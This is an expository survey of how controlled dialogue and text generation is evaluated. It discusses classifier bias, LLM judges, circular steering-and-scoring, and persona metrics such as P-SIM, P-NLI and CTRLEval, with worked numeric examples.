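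*An Invariant Learning Characterization of Controlled Text Generation* (2023) describes how a classifier can mislabel generated text. If toxic posts in an internet forum tend to be ungrammatical, a classifier trained on them may learn to treat bad grammar as a sign of toxicity. It would then miss toxic sentences from a language model, which writes grammatically. The opposite error could occur in dialogue. A model steered towards happiness may put "great" into replies that no reader would find happy, and a classifier that relies on the word would label them happy. A classifier may also give garbled replies a default label, as *The Illusion of Control* (2026) documents.

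Classifier scores can disagree with human judgement of generated text. *Delete, Retrieve, Generate* (2018), a study of rewriting sentences to change their sentiment or style, compared systems' classifier scores with people's judgements of whether the attribute had changed. The two sometimes correlated well, but not at all on a dataset of Amazon reviews.

Error rates can also differ between two systems that the same classifier scores. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had language models mark other models' answers to exam questions. The judge model Gemma 4 had a $J$ of 0.64 for one model's answers and 0.67 for the other's on mathematics, but 0.18 and 0.53 on biology. Applying one model's error rates to both can then make the comparison less accurate, and in Fiedler's biology test one such comparison favoured the wrong model with high confidence.

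The same thing could easily happen with emotions. Suppose 60% of the replies from each of two systems are happy, and the classifier's sensitivity is 0.9 for both, but its specificity is 0.8 for the first system and 0.7 for the second. The observed scores are 62% and 66%. Correcting both with the first system's rates gives 60% and 66%, which widens the gap from 4 points to about 6, even though the two systems produce happy replies equally often.

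The safest remedy is to have people label a random sample of each system's own replies. Fiedler got steadier results from a method called PPI++, which uses such a sample differently:

$$\theta \approx \text{human rate on the sample} + \lambda \times (\text{classifier's rate on all replies} - \text{classifier's rate on the sample})$$

The human labels provide the estimate, and the classifier only adjusts it for differences between the sample and the full set. The weight $\lambda$ is smaller when the classifier is less informative, so a poor classifier does little harm to the estimate. This method needs more human labelling than reusing one set of error rates, because every new system needs its own labels.

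Labels must also be at the same level as the score. *Catching One in Five* (2026) applies the Rogan–Gladen correction to a judge model that looks for faults in multi-turn conversations with transaction agents. A reported fault rate of 10% would imply a true rate of 29% to 56%. The paper offers this range only as a rough illustration, because the calculation used sensitivity for kinds of fault rather than individual turns, and nobody had measured specificity.

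### Twelve systems and three classifiers

Lorandi and Belz carried out the largest direct test of how much a system's score depends on who measures it. They found 44 papers on controlling sentiment, topic or the inclusion of given keywords, but only ten came with both public code and trained models. Their final twelve systems included two general-purpose language models, Falcon 40B and Llama 2 70B, which they controlled through prompts.

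The systems continued prompts from four datasets: 35 short sentence openings, 5,000 neutral prompts from web text, 1,571 items from a story-writing test and 625 image captions. Each system wrote one text for every value of an attribute it could control. Lorandi and Belz repeated this with three random seeds and scored the sentiment and topic texts with three classifiers each. The table shows some results as percentages, with each classifier's accuracy on human-written reviews or news for comparison. The middle column gives results from a T5 model for sentiment and a BERT model for topic.

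| | DistilBERT | T5 / BERT | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sentiment** | | | |
| GeDi | 95.0 | 97.6 | 81.0 |
| Prior CTG | 92.8 | 92.8 | 92.3 |
| DExperts | 50.5 | 50.3 | 50.4 |
| Human-written reviews | 90.5 | 95.2 | 85.7 |
| **Topic** | | | |
| Prior CTG | 87.0 | 85.6 | 80.2 |
| PPLM | 68.6 | 65.9 | 81.9 |
| Llama 2, no examples in prompt | 59.2 | 59.9 | 47.6 |
| Human-written news | 94.8 | 93.8 | 94.6 |

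The topic results are the clearest evidence that a classifier's accuracy on human text does not carry over to generated text. All three classifiers were trained on the same news dataset, and their accuracies on human-written news are within about one point of each other. On PPLM's texts, their scores differ by as much as 16 points. Prior CTG scores 18 points higher than PPLM with DistilBERT, but slightly lower with DeBERTa.

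For sentiment, GeDi scores 97.6% with T5 as the classifier and 81.0% with DeBERTa. Part of this gap was predictable because DeBERTa misses 27% of positive reviews. Even a system that always expressed the requested sentiment should score only about 86% with DeBERTa, compared with 95% with T5. But Prior CTG scores 92.3% with DeBERTa, and putting that score into the correction formula with the error rates from reviews gives an impossible true rate of about 109%. DeBERTa must therefore make fewer errors on generated texts than on reviews, probably because systems built to push sentiment write blunter texts than real customers do, and these are easier to classify.

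The work that introduced Prior CTG also supplied the DeBERTa classifier, which is the only one of the three that ranks Prior CTG above GeDi. That might be a coincidence, but it is a good reason not to rely solely on a classifier from a system's developers.

Lorandi and Belz average the three scores. They rejected a majority vote because DeBERTa agrees least with the other two and would usually be outvoted. The choice hardly affects the overall ranking, since system scores under the two methods correlate at 0.99 for sentiment and 0.98 for topic. In sentiment, though, Prior CTG ranks first under averaging and third under voting, while GeDi moves from third to first.

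A program can check for keywords without a trained classifier, but the score depends on whether a text must contain one of the requested keywords or all of them. BOLT's texts contained at least one 99% of the time and all of them 27% of the time.

### Published and re-scored results

For six of the systems, Lorandi and Belz could compare their scores with the original papers' results on the same dataset.

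| System | Attribute | Published | Re-scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | sentiment | 99.7 | 91.6 |
| CAT-PAW | sentiment | 52.1 | 65.2 |
| BOLT | sentiment | 80.1 | 64.9 |
| PPLM | sentiment | 78.8 | 82.2 |
| DExperts | sentiment | 95.4 | 50.5 |
| DisCup | sentiment | 94.3 | 92.2 |
| Prior CTG | topic | 97.8 | 89.7 |
| CAT-PAW | topic | 49.1 | 76.5 |

Five of the eight scores fell and three rose. The Pearson correlation between the columns is 0.31, which is not statistically significant with so few pairs. Lorandi and Belz conclude that published claims may substantially misrepresent what systems can do.

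That conclusion rests heavily on DExperts. Without it, the correlation over the other seven pairs is about 0.74. DExperts is also the only case that a poor choice of classifier cannot explain, because all three classifiers put it at about 50%, the score expected from a system that ignored the request. Either the method does not work with its default settings on these prompts, or the control failed to take effect when Lorandi and Belz ran the code. The scores don't show which explanation is right. Re-scoring also doesn't always expose inflated results, since CAT-PAW's topic score rose by 27 points.

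The study has other limits for anyone interested in dialogue. The systems continued a text rather than replying to a person, and sentiment and news topics are easier to define than emotions or speech acts. Most of the systems use GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and even the two general-purpose models are several generations old. Above all, Lorandi and Belz collected no human ratings, so their results show that the scores disagree but not which score is right. The average of three classifiers could be wrong too.

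### A language model as a second opinion

A second study by the same researchers is more reassuring. In *Output Composability of QLoRA PEFT Modules for Plug-and-Play Attribute-Controlled Text Generation*, Lorandi and Belz (2026) trained small add-on modules that make a language model write about a requested topic. They used the same three topic classifiers, all trained on a dataset called AG News. Some of the modules were also trained on AG News, so the classifiers might have scored those modules too highly.

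To check whether classifier bias had distorted their conclusions, Lorandi and Belz had Command R+, a large language model that follows instructions, label the texts as well. The Pearson correlations between its scores and the classifiers' average for 21 versions of the system, on five sets of prompts, ranged from 0.92 to 0.96, and they found no sign of such distortion.

That is a fair reading for the ranking of systems, but the classifiers showed larger improvements than Command R+ did. On AG News prompts, the classifiers' average for Llama 3 rose from 64.6% to 90.7% when it received a module trained on AG News, a gain of 26 points. In Command R+'s scores, it rose from 75.7% to 84.5%, a gain of 9 points. The other two language models gained 25 and 31 points with the classifiers, against 13 and 21 with Command R+. One would expect this pattern if the classifiers favoured texts in the style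 of AG News. A correlation coefficient can't reveal it, because enlarging all the differences between systems by the same factor leaves the correlation unchanged.

The high correlations here are compatible with the low one over the eight published results. Command R+ and the classifiers labelled the same texts, whereas the published and re-scored results came from separate runs, with different classifiers and possibly different settings. Two reasonable scorers will often rank systems in nearly the same order if they score the same texts. Copying a percentage from one paper into another paper's table is much riskier. Command R+ is also not a human rater, and it could make some of the same mistakes as the classifiers.

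### When the same classifier steers and scores

Attribute accuracy becomes circular when the classifier that scores the replies also helped produce them, either by labelling the training data or by guiding the system's choice of words. The system can then learn the classifier's mistakes, which the classifier will count as successes.

Using one classifier both to choose replies and to score them can inflate its false-positive rate. Suppose a system writes five candidate replies, none of them happy, and a classifier with a specificity of 0.8 picks the one it rates happiest. If its errors on the five are independent, it has a $1 - 0.8^5 \approx 0.67$ chance of wrongly accepting at least one. When the same classifier then scores the chosen reply, its false-positive rate is 67% instead of 20%. An outside classifier with unrelated errors would keep its usual false-positive rate.

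The DASC system is an example of circular scoring in dialogue. In *Semantic Space Grounded Weighted Decoding for Multi-Attribute Controllable Dialogue Generation*, Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2023) wanted to control gender style, emotion and whether a reply is a question. Their Chinese dataset had no labels for these, so they used other data to train one classifier for gender style (94.98% accuracy) and one for emotion (93.96%). For questions, they checked for a question mark. They labelled about 353,000 training utterances with these tools, trained DASC on them, and scored its replies with the same tools.

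They also asked two volunteers to judge replies to 100 contexts, which makes the effect of the circularity visible. In the table, Baseline has no attribute control, and Rerank uses the scoring classifiers to pick the best of five baseline replies. All figures are percentages.

| System | Gender, classifier | Gender, people | Emotion, classifier | Emotion, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 68.5 | 80 | 46.3 | 55 |
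| Rerank | 75.5 | 81 | 54.9 | 62 |
| CTRL | 85.3 | 85 | 77.5 | 82 |
| Director | 95.8 | 87 | 86.7 | 87 |
| DASC | 95.9 | 88 | 86.1 | 88 |

The classifiers and the volunteers rank the systems almost identically. For emotion, the improvement from Baseline to DASC is also similar, at 40 points when scored by the classifier and 33 when scored by the volunteers. For gender style, it is 27 points when scored by the classifier and only 8 when scored by the volunteers.

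One cause, which Zhang and colleagues noticed, is that the volunteers objected to stereotypes, such as a "male" reply that mentions being a soldier or a "female" one that mentions looking after babies. If the gender classifier treats such occupations as evidence of gender, it will label the training data that way, DASC will learn to write about them, and the classifier will count the resulting replies as correct. The volunteers might also have been lenient towards the baseline, since a neutral reply is hard to call wrong for either gender. They judged a small sample with a more even mix of emotions than the full test set, so the two sets of percentages aren't strictly comparable.

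DASC scored 100% for questions because it only had to learn to produce a question mark. The volunteers, who also recognised questions without one, gave it 97%.

Training a separate evaluator avoids the most obvious problem. Shin and colleagues did this for DailyDialog, using different models to steer the replies and to score them. They had no emotion or speech-act labels for MultiWOZ, a dataset of conversations about booking hotels, trains and restaurants, so they labelled the data with the evaluating classifiers and treated those labels as correct. Their MultiWOZ results are therefore circular in the same way as DASC's, and the improvement in emotion accuracy from 73.99% to 75.31% is weaker evidence than a similar improvement on DailyDialog.

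Another option is to report both scores, as *Mix and Match* (2022) does. It gives accuracy according to the "internal" classifier that guided the generation and according to "external" classifiers that had no part in it, because a system naturally does well on the classifier it was built to satisfy. A large gap between the two would suggest that the system has exploited the internal classifier's errors. This can also happen with images. In *ScoreDial*, Tang, Ishii and colleagues (2026) found that an image generator matched every requested level of a tyre's apparent grip almost exactly when scored by the model that steered it, but scores from an independent model barely changed.

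Overlap between a system's data and its evaluator's data does not always affect the results. *Attribute Alignment* (2021) compares a sentiment classifier trained on part of the system's own dataset with one trained on separate film reviews, and the two gave similar results on the generated texts. However, reviews express sentiment in much the same way across datasets, and neither classifier had been used to steer the system.

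An evaluator trained separately from the steering classifier can still learn the same labelling habits. In the DailyDialog experiments, both learned from the same annotators' labels. If those annotators usually labelled utterances like reply A as "inform", the steering classifier would discourage such replies when a question was requested, and the evaluator would mark them wrong.

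## Persona sentences checked by similarity and entailment

Classifiers with fixed labels work for emotions and speech acts, but there are too many persona sentences for this approach. A classifier would need a label for each sentence and enough example replies to learn it from. In *Dialogue Natural Language Inference*, Welleck, Weston and colleagues (2018) annotated 10,832 persona sentences from Persona-Chat alone.

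Zeng and colleagues had the same problem when generating replies. CatPrompt trains a separate set of vectors for every attribute value, so on ConvAI2 it would have needed well over 200 million trainable parameters, while the whole DialoGPT model it steers has 117 million. So they left CatPrompt out of the ConvAI2 experiment.

Automatic metrics usually take both the persona sentence and the reply as input and score the relation between them, so they can handle persona sentences that their developers never saw. Two common scores are P-SIM, which uses cosine similarity, and P-NLI, which uses an entailment model.

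### Cosine similarity

P-SIM comes from Du and Ji (2021), in *SIDECONTROL*. They represent each word by 100 numbers from GloVe, a published set of word vectors in which words that occur in similar company have similar vectors. They remove very common words from the persona and the reply, then compute the cosine of the angle between the two texts' vectors:

$$\text{P-SIM} = \frac{\mathbf{p} \cdot \mathbf{r}}{\lVert \mathbf{p} \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{r} \rVert}$$

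Here $\mathbf{p}$ is the vector for the persona and $\mathbf{r}$ is the vector for the reply. The score is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Du and Ji don't specify how they combine the word vectors of a text into one, but averaging them is standard.

An example with invented vectors of two numbers per word shows what happens to the skating replies. The first number stands for winter sports and the second for feelings.

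| Word | Winter sports | Feelings |
|---|---|---|
| like | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| hate | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| skate | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| ice | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| morning | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The word vectors in the persona sentence "I like to skate" average to (0.5, 0.5). Those in reply E, "I hate to skate", average to (0.55, 0.45), which gives a cosine of 0.995. Reply D, "I was out on the ice all morning", keeps only "ice" and "morning", which average to (0.5, 0.1) and give a cosine of 0.83. Reply E scores higher even though it contradicts the persona, because "like" and "hate" have similar vectors. This is usually true of real word vectors too, since people use the two words in much the same sentences.

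Du and Ji's results on ConvAI2 give reason for caution in using P-SIM to measure control. DialoGPT scored 0.638 without control and 0.753 with their SideControl method, while BlenderBot, another chatbot, scored 0.746 without control. Switching chatbots therefore raised the score almost as much as adding SideControl did.

### Entailment models

An entailment model takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates the probability that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (the neutral outcome). Researchers call this task natural language inference, or NLI. Lin, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Personalizing Dialogue Agents via Meta-Learning*, turned the outcomes into a score called $C$. The reply is the premise and each persona sentence in turn is the hypothesis. An entailment counts as 1, a neutral outcome as 0 and a contradiction as −1, and $C$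 is the total over the whole persona:

$$C = \text{number of persona sentences entailed} - \text{number contradicted}$$

This scoring is still used, with variations. The sum can hide contradictions, because three entailments and one contradiction score 2, the same as two entailments and no contradiction. *Exploring Persona Sentiment Sensitivity in Personalized Dialogue Generation* (2025) therefore reports a contradiction ratio alongside $C$.

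*Persona-Aware Alignment Framework for Personalized Dialogue Generation* (2025) reverses the direction and tests whether the persona sentence entails the reply. In strict logic, a reply that adds any detail missing from the persona sentence would count as neutral. For example, "I like to skate" does not entail "I skate every day and love it", although the reverse is true.

In practice, the difference may be smaller, because the entailment models used for dialogue have learned something looser than logic. Lin and colleagues trained theirs on Dialogue NLI, the dataset that Welleck and colleagues built from Persona-Chat, and it classified 88% of the test pairs correctly. Most of the labels come from a procedure rather than from people comparing two sentences:

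1. Workers summarised each persona sentence as a triple, such as (i, have_pet, dog).
2. A program gave an utterance the same triple if the speaker's persona contained that sentence and the utterance either mentioned the last item ("dog") or had very similar word vectors to the sentence.
3. Two sentences with the same triple became an entailment pair. Clashing triples, such as liking and disliking the same activity, produced contradictions. Utterances with no triple counted as neutral.

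Under these rules, a statement about listening to music to focus for "my chess tournaments" entails "i like to play chess", although many people compete at things they don't enjoy. Contradiction is also defined loosely, as any two statements that the same person is unlikely to make. Welleck and colleagues had three people label each test pair, and at least two agreed with the procedure's label on 75% of pairs. A model that reproduced the procedure's labels perfectly would therefore still often disagree with people. The second step also uses word-vector similarity, which makes P-NLI less independent of P-SIM than it appears.

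### Topic, consistency, implication and expression

A reply can be related to a persona sentence in at least four ways. It can be on the same topic. It can be consistent with the sentence, meaning that one person could truthfully say both. It can imply the sentence, so that if the reply is true, the sentence must be too. Or it can express the sentence, so that a reader would learn that fact about the speaker from the reply. When a persona is requested, the reply should express the sentence, but neither the similarity score nor the entailment score measures this directly.

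| Reply | Same topic as "I like to skate" | Consistent with it | Implies it | Expresses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Skating is my favourite hobby." | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| D: "I was out on the ice all morning." | loosely | yes | no | to most readers |
| E: "I hate to skate." | yes | no | no | no |
| B: "Congratulations, that is wonderful news." | no | yes | no | no |

P-SIM mostly follows the topic column, so it scores E above D. P-NLI should label E correctly, because Dialogue NLI contains many pairs in which one person likes what another dislikes. But a strict entailment model would label D neutral, since the speaker might have been ice fishing. A model trained on Dialogue NLI would probably do the same, because D doesn't contain the word "skate" and the labelling program would be unlikely to give it a triple. B is also neutral, so D, which conveys the persona, would get the same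 score as B, which has nothing to do with it.

The problem gets worse if an evaluator only counts contradictions. Reply B is consistent with almost any persona, so a chatbot that said nothing about itself would look perfect. *PICon* (2026), which questions persona chatbots over many turns, concludes that the absence of contradictions is necessary but not sufficient. Its consistency score is the harmonic mean of a non-contradiction score and a cooperation score. A chatbot that scores 1.0 for non-contradiction and 0.2 for cooperation gets 0.33, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.6.

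People can make the distinction if the rating scale has a separate score for each case. In *Score Before You Speak* (2025), raters gave 1 to a reply that contradicted the persona, 2 to one that neither reflected nor contradicted it, and 3 to one that reflected it "directly or indirectly". On this scale, E gets 1, B gets 2 and D can get 3.

### Results on ConvAI2

Zeng and colleagues used both metrics to score six systems on combinations of persona sentences that were not in the training data. Three of the systems generated their replies without access to the persona.

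| System | Receives the persona | P-SIM | P-NLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT, unmodified | no | 60.16 | 72.47 |
| Prompt tuning | no | 64.84 | 74.30 |
| Fine-tuning | no | 65.48 | 69.50 |
| PPLM | yes | 59.90 | 75.98 |
| CTRL | yes | 65.20 | 77.65 |
| DCG | yes | 69.03 | 81.20 |

The fine-tuned model scores five points higher than unmodified DialoGPT on P-SIM but three points lower on P-NLI. Both results could be accurate for what each metric measures. A model fine-tuned on ConvAI2 learns to chat about its pets, job and hobbies, and without a persona it has to invent them. Its replies may therefore be closer in topic to the persona sentences and also contradict them more often. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the scores. Neither model could have expressed the persona except by luck, so a good measure of expression would give both a low score.

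In this table, P-SIM does not separate the systems given the persona from those without it. PPLM was given the persona but has the lowest P-SIM score, and CTRL scores slightly below a fine-tuned model that was not given it. P-NLI ranks the three systems with the persona above the three without it, but its scale is hard to interpret because a model without the persona gets 72%. Zeng and colleagues cite Lin and colleagues for P-NLI but give no formula for turning its three outcomes (entailment, neutral and contradiction) into a percentage. If neutral replies count as wholly or partly consistent, that would explain why every system scores so high.

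Neither P-SIM nor P-NLI agreed with human ratings of single replies. Zeng and colleagues had five people rate how well replies from three systems showed the persona. The Pearson correlation with these ratings was −0.07 for P-SIM and −0.09 for P-NLI, and the Spearman correlations were 0.01 and −0.07. At most 300 replies were rated, so the margin of error is at least 0.11. The negative coefficients could therefore be due to chance, but the results do rule out strong agreement. Zeng and colleagues' own metric, MAE, had a Pearson correlation of 0.58 on the same replies, so the raters were not simply answering at random.

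Several things could explain the result, and the published figures can't separate them:

- The entailment model may have been unsuited to conversation. Zeng and colleagues don't report its training data, and this matters a great deal. When Welleck and colleagues trained a model called InferSent on image captions, it was right on 47% of the Dialogue NLI pairs that people had confirmed, compared with 90% when they trained it on dialogue. RoBERTa, which Zeng and colleagues used, is a newer model and would probably adapt better.
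- The raters reserved their top score for replies with clear attribute words. An entailment model has no reason to reward these, although P-SIM should have benefited.
- One of the three systems may have lowered the correlations. It was a version of DCG without part of its training, and the raters gave it the lowest average, 1.61 out of 3, against 1.70 for CTRL. Both metrics put it above CTRL.

This is also one small study of one implementation of each metric, and other work has found more favorable results for entailment. Lin and colleagues had crowdworkers rate 300 replies as consistent, neutral or contradictory, and compared the average ratings with $C$.

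| Source of replies | $C$ | Human rating of consistency |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.33 | 0.234 |
| PAML, their own method | 0.20 | 0.197 |
| Model given the persona | 0.07 | 0.011 |
| Model fine-tuned on the speaker's other dialogues | 0.00 | 0.038 |

They take this to confirm that $C$ is meaningful. The Pearson correlation over the four rows is 0.93, but four points are too few to rule out chance. A score can rank systems well but judge single replies poorly, so this result doesn't contradict the one from Zeng and colleagues. The crowdworkers also rated consistency, which is closer to what an entailment model measures than the presence of attribute words is.

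Welleck and colleagues used an entailment model to rank contradictory replies lower among a chatbot's candidates. People had 100 conversations with this chatbot and 100 with a version that lacked the entailment model. After an adjustment for lenient and strict raters, the share of utterances that people marked as contradictory was 16% with the model and 25% without it, and the share marked as consistent was 35% with it and 27% without. Each figure is uncertain by 6 to 8 points, so the improvement is likely but not certain. The result suggests that entailment models can find some of the contradictions that people notice, which is a narrower task than recognising that a reply expresses a persona.

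### Two persona sentences out of five

Both metrics usually cover the whole persona, which creates a problem even if every comparison is correct. In the ConvAI2 example from Zeng and colleagues, the speaker sometimes writes poetry, likes black, sings in a punk band, likes to skate and wants to visit the UK. The other person has just said they love camping. The human answer mentions only poetry and ice skating (misspelt as "ice stating").

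If entailment counts as 1 and neutral as 0, the human reply scores 1, 0, 0, 1 and 0 on the five persona facts, an average of 0.4. A reply that recited all five would score 1.0 but would be a strange response to a remark about camping. P-SIM has the same problem, because "black", "punk" and "UK" move the persona's vector away from the vector of any sensible reply.

Two out of five persona sentences is a lot for one reply to reflect. In an example from Du and Ji, someone asks whether the speaker has any animals, and the human reply mentions the speaker's two cats but not the Olympic gold medal, the thousand hats, the favourite season or the vanilla ice cream. Human replies in Lin and colleagues' study averaged a $C$ of only 0.33, although each persona had four or five sentences. Maximising $C$ will soon push a system past the human level and make the conversation worse.

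Using the best-matching sentence instead of the average would remove the penalty for leaving facts out, but a reply could then state one fact, contradict another and still get the full score. *Attribute Controlled Dialogue Prompting* (Liu, Rashid and colleagues, 2023) has a better fix for P-SIM. It uses FoCus, a dataset of conversations about landmarks in which people marked the persona sentences that each answer used, and compares the reply with those sentences only.

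With this change, similarity scores were higher for the system that raters preferred in all three of the raters' comparisons. In each, raters compared replies from Liu, Rashid and colleagues' main system with replies from a rival system and chose the one that fitted the persona better, or neither.

| Rival system | Main system's lead in similarity (points) | Raters preferring the main system | Raters preferring the rival |
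|---|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt tuning | 3.7 | 41.3% | 5.3% |
| Prefix tuning | −0.6 | 22.7% | 26.7% |
| Simpler version of the main system | 5.2 | 29.3% | 21.3% |

The sizes of the leads don't match well, because the largest lead in similarity goes with a fairly small lead among the raters. The three correct directions could also be luck, since guessing would get all three right one time in eight. The remedy also requires someone to mark which facts belong in the reply. That judgement comes from a human answer, so the metric is no longer fully independent of references.

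*Eval4Sim* (2026) keeps the whole persona but doesn't treat a higher score as always better. It measures how often utterances contradict persona sentences, counting only contradictions that the entailment model predicts with at least 0.7 confidence. It then compares the chatbot's results with those of human conversations from Persona-Chat, so a chatbot gains nothing by mentioning its persona in every sentence if people don't do the same.

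### Mapping similarity onto a human scale

A P-SIM of 65 has no obvious meaning. Berthe-Pardo, Michel and colleagues (2026), in *S-VoCAL*, have a method for making such numbers readable. Their task is to work out facts about characters in novels, such as origin or occupation, so that an audiobook can give each character a fitting voice. They compare a predicted value with the recorded one, for example "speech disorder" with "stuttering", in three steps:

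1. Qwen3, a recent language model adapted to produce vectors, turns both values into vectors. It also receives an instruction for the attribute, so the vectors can emphasise what matters for an occupation or an illness.
2. A program computes the cosine similarity.
3. Isotonic regression converts the similarity into a score on the human raters' scale from 0 to 1. This technique finds the best-fitting curve that never falls as similarity rises.

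The third step is useful because the same similarity can correspond to different human scores for different attributes. For one of the tested systems, an average similarity of 0.43 for residence became a human-scale score of 0.50, while 0.56 for occupation became only 0.52. The similarities themselves correlated fairly well with human scores, with Spearman correlations from 0.52 for physical health to 0.86 for the type of non-human character. Correlations for BERTScore, an older similarity metric, ranged from −0.10 to 0.63. The samples were small, with 37 to 121 items per attribute, and Berthe-Pardo and colleagues say that the converted scores allow only a partial interpretation.

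Applying this to dialogue would be harder. S-VoCAL compares two short values of the same kind, one of which is known to be correct, whereas a persona metric has to find the relevant fact somewhere in a reply. Nobody could fit a separate curve for each persona sentence, although one curve per kind of fact, such as pets or jobs, might be feasible. A bigger problem is that the conversion can't reverse the order of two replies, because its curve never falls. If reply E is more similar to "I like to skate" than reply D is, E's converted score will be at least as high as D's. The better vectors might correct a wrong order.

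### Scoring one statement at a time

A single label for a whole reply can hide a contradiction within it. Du and Ji print their own system's reply to the question about animals, in which the speaker claims to be too busy for pets and then mentions having two cats. The persona includes "i love cats and have two cats", so the shared words would raise the reply's P-SIM score. An entailment model assigns one label to the whole reply, even though the reply both states and denies that fact.

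*Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior* (2025) avoids this by splitting a text into atomic units, each making a single point, and scoring each unit for the level of a personality trait or value it shows. One metric measures how closely the units match the assigned persona, and two others measure consistency. A text that is extroverted in half its statements and withdrawn in the other half is no longer rated as moderately sociable.

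The method was designed for traits and long texts, but the same idea would suit persona sentences. An evaluator could split the reply about pets into separate statements and compare each one with every persona sentence. This would give one entailment and one contradiction, reported separately instead of cancelling out. Splitting does not help with reply D, which is already a single statement. To give D credit, the scorer must infer skating from ice, as a reader does. An evaluator might do better to ask a judge model directly whether the reply conveys the fact.

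## One probability score for labels and sentences

Trained classifiers can check category labels, and similarity and entailment scores can check persona sentences. A pretrained language model could in principle check both, because a developer can write either one into the model's input as text and use the probability of a particular word as the score. Two metrics that work this way are CTRLEval, from Ke and colleagues, and MAE, from Zeng and colleagues. CTRLEval uses a pretrained model unchanged, while MAE adds a small trained component and covers labels and sentences with a single method.

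### A word's probability as a score

A pretrained model can assign a probability to any word that might fill a gap in a text. With an unfinished sentence added, reply B from the running example becomes "Congratulations, that is wonderful news. It was ___." A model trained on a lot of text should give "good" a much higher probability than "bad". The probability of "good" is then a rough measure of how positive the reply is, and it requires no labelled examples.

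The raw probability is hard to interpret because many other words also fit the gap, such as "great", "yesterday" and "about". Even after a cheerful reply, "good" might get a probability of only 0.08. Comparing the label words only with each other solves this. If "bad" gets 0.02, the score for "positive" is $0.08/(0.08 + 0.02) = 0.8$.

Some bias remains. If the model gives "good" a higher probability than "bad" after almost any text, all replies will look more positive than they are. The result also depends on the wording around the gap, since "Just ___!" might make different words likely than "It was ___." CTRLEval addresses this by averaging over many wordings.

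### How CTRLEval combines patterns

Ke and colleagues use PEGASUS, a model with 568 million parameters trained to restore missing parts of texts. They give it a set of patterns for each attribute. Each pattern has a prompt with a gap, such as "It was ___.", and a verbalizer, which assigns a word to each label, such as "good" for positive and "bad" for negative.

Let $Y$ be the text, $a$ the requested label and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of all labels. Write $f_j(Y)$ for the text with prompt $j$ attached and $v_j(a)$ for the word that stands for label $a$. The score from pattern $j$ is the share of the label words' total probability that goes to the requested one:

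$$s_j = \frac{P(v_j(a) \mid f_j(Y))}{\sum_{a' \in \mathcal{A}} P(v_j(a') \mid f_j(Y))}$$

The final score $S$ is a weighted average over the patterns. Each pattern's weight $\beta_j$ depends on $w_j$, the total probability of all its label words:

$$w_j = \sum_{a' \in \mathcal{A}} P(v_j(a') \mid f_j(Y)), \qquad \beta_j = \frac{w_j}{\sum_k w_k}, \qquad S = \sum_j \beta_j s_j$$

Ke and colleagues assume that a pattern suits a text if the model is likely to fill the gap with a label word, no matter which label the word supports. An example with invented probabilities for reply B and two patterns shows the effect of this assumption.

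| | "It was ___." | "Just ___!" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "good" | 0.080 | 0.004 |
| Probability of "bad" | 0.020 | 0.006 |
| Total, $w_j$ | 0.100 | 0.010 |
| Score for "positive", $s_j$ | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Weight, $\beta_j$ | 0.91 | 0.09 |

The weighted score is $0.91 \times 0.80 + 0.09 \times 0.40 \approx 0.76$, whereas a plain average would be 0.60. The second pattern favours "bad" but has little weight because neither word fits its gap well.

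Multiplying $\beta_j$ by $s_j$ cancels $w_j$, so the final score is the requested label's total probability over all patterns divided by the total for all labels. In the example, that is $(0.080 + 0.004)/(0.100 + 0.010) \approx 0.76$. A few patterns can therefore dominate the score if their label words are very probable.

For sentiment, Ke and colleagues expanded three prompts to 24 by paraphrasing them and changing the word order. Combining these with three pairs of label words (good and bad, positive and negative, great and terrible) gave 72 patterns. For topics, they used 32 prompts, with the topics' names ("computers", "politics", "religion" and "science") as label words.

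CTRLEval's scores for all the labels add up to one, so "inform" and "question" cannot both score above 0.5 for a mixed reply like reply A. A classifier has the same problem. Even when a reply has no emotion, its scores for the six emotions must still add up to one.

The formula also needs a complete list of labels and a suitable word for each. "Happy" and "sad" fit naturally into a gap, but hardly anyone would write "commissive" after a promise to help. A persona sentence such as "I like to skate" has no obvious list of alternatives to put in the denominator.

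Besides attributes, CTRLEval scores a text's coherence and its consistency with a given opening. For coherence, it hides each sentence in turn and measures how probable that sentence is given the others. This can't work for a one-sentence reply, because there are no other sentences to predict it from. For consistency, it measures how probable the continuation is given the opening, and how probable the opening is given the continuation. Developers could adapt this measure to a dialogue context and a reply.

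### CTRLEval and human ratings

Ke and colleagues tested CTRLEval on continuations of short openings such as "The painting". Four systems (CTRL, PPLM, GeDi and CoCon) each generated three texts for every combination of opening and label. This produced 360 texts for sentiment (15 openings, two labels) and 960 for topic (20 openings, four labels). The texts were roughly four to five times as long as the dialogue replies that Zeng and colleagues later used.

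Crowdworkers rated each text from 1 to 5 on each aspect, and Ke and colleagues averaged five valid ratings. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.626 for the sentiment texts and 0.622 for the topic texts. To catch careless raters, Ke and colleagues included a deliberately damaged text in every survey and rejected submissions that rated it above the others. But shuffling or dropping sentences can make a text incoherent without changing its topic or sentiment, so this check is less useful for attribute ratings than for coherence ratings.

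The table gives some of the correlations with the attribute ratings. BLEURT is a neural metric that Ke and colleagues trained on additional human ratings. BARTScore and perplexity use a language model to measure how probable a text is. The discriminator is an attribute classifier trained on labelled reviews or news.

| | Sentiment, Pearson | Sentiment, Spearman | Topic, Pearson | Topic, Spearman |
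|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTRLEval | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Discriminator | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| BLEURT | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| BARTScore | 0.00 | −0.05 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Perplexity (GPT) | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

Ke and colleagues conclude that CTRLEval beats the other metrics by a large margin. It does beat perplexity and BARTScore, but, as Ke and colleagues note, those give a general score that ignores the requested label. The discriminator is the only strong baseline in the table. CTRLEval clearly beats it on topics, but on sentiment their Spearman correlations differ by less than 0.01, which is effectively a tie with 360 texts.

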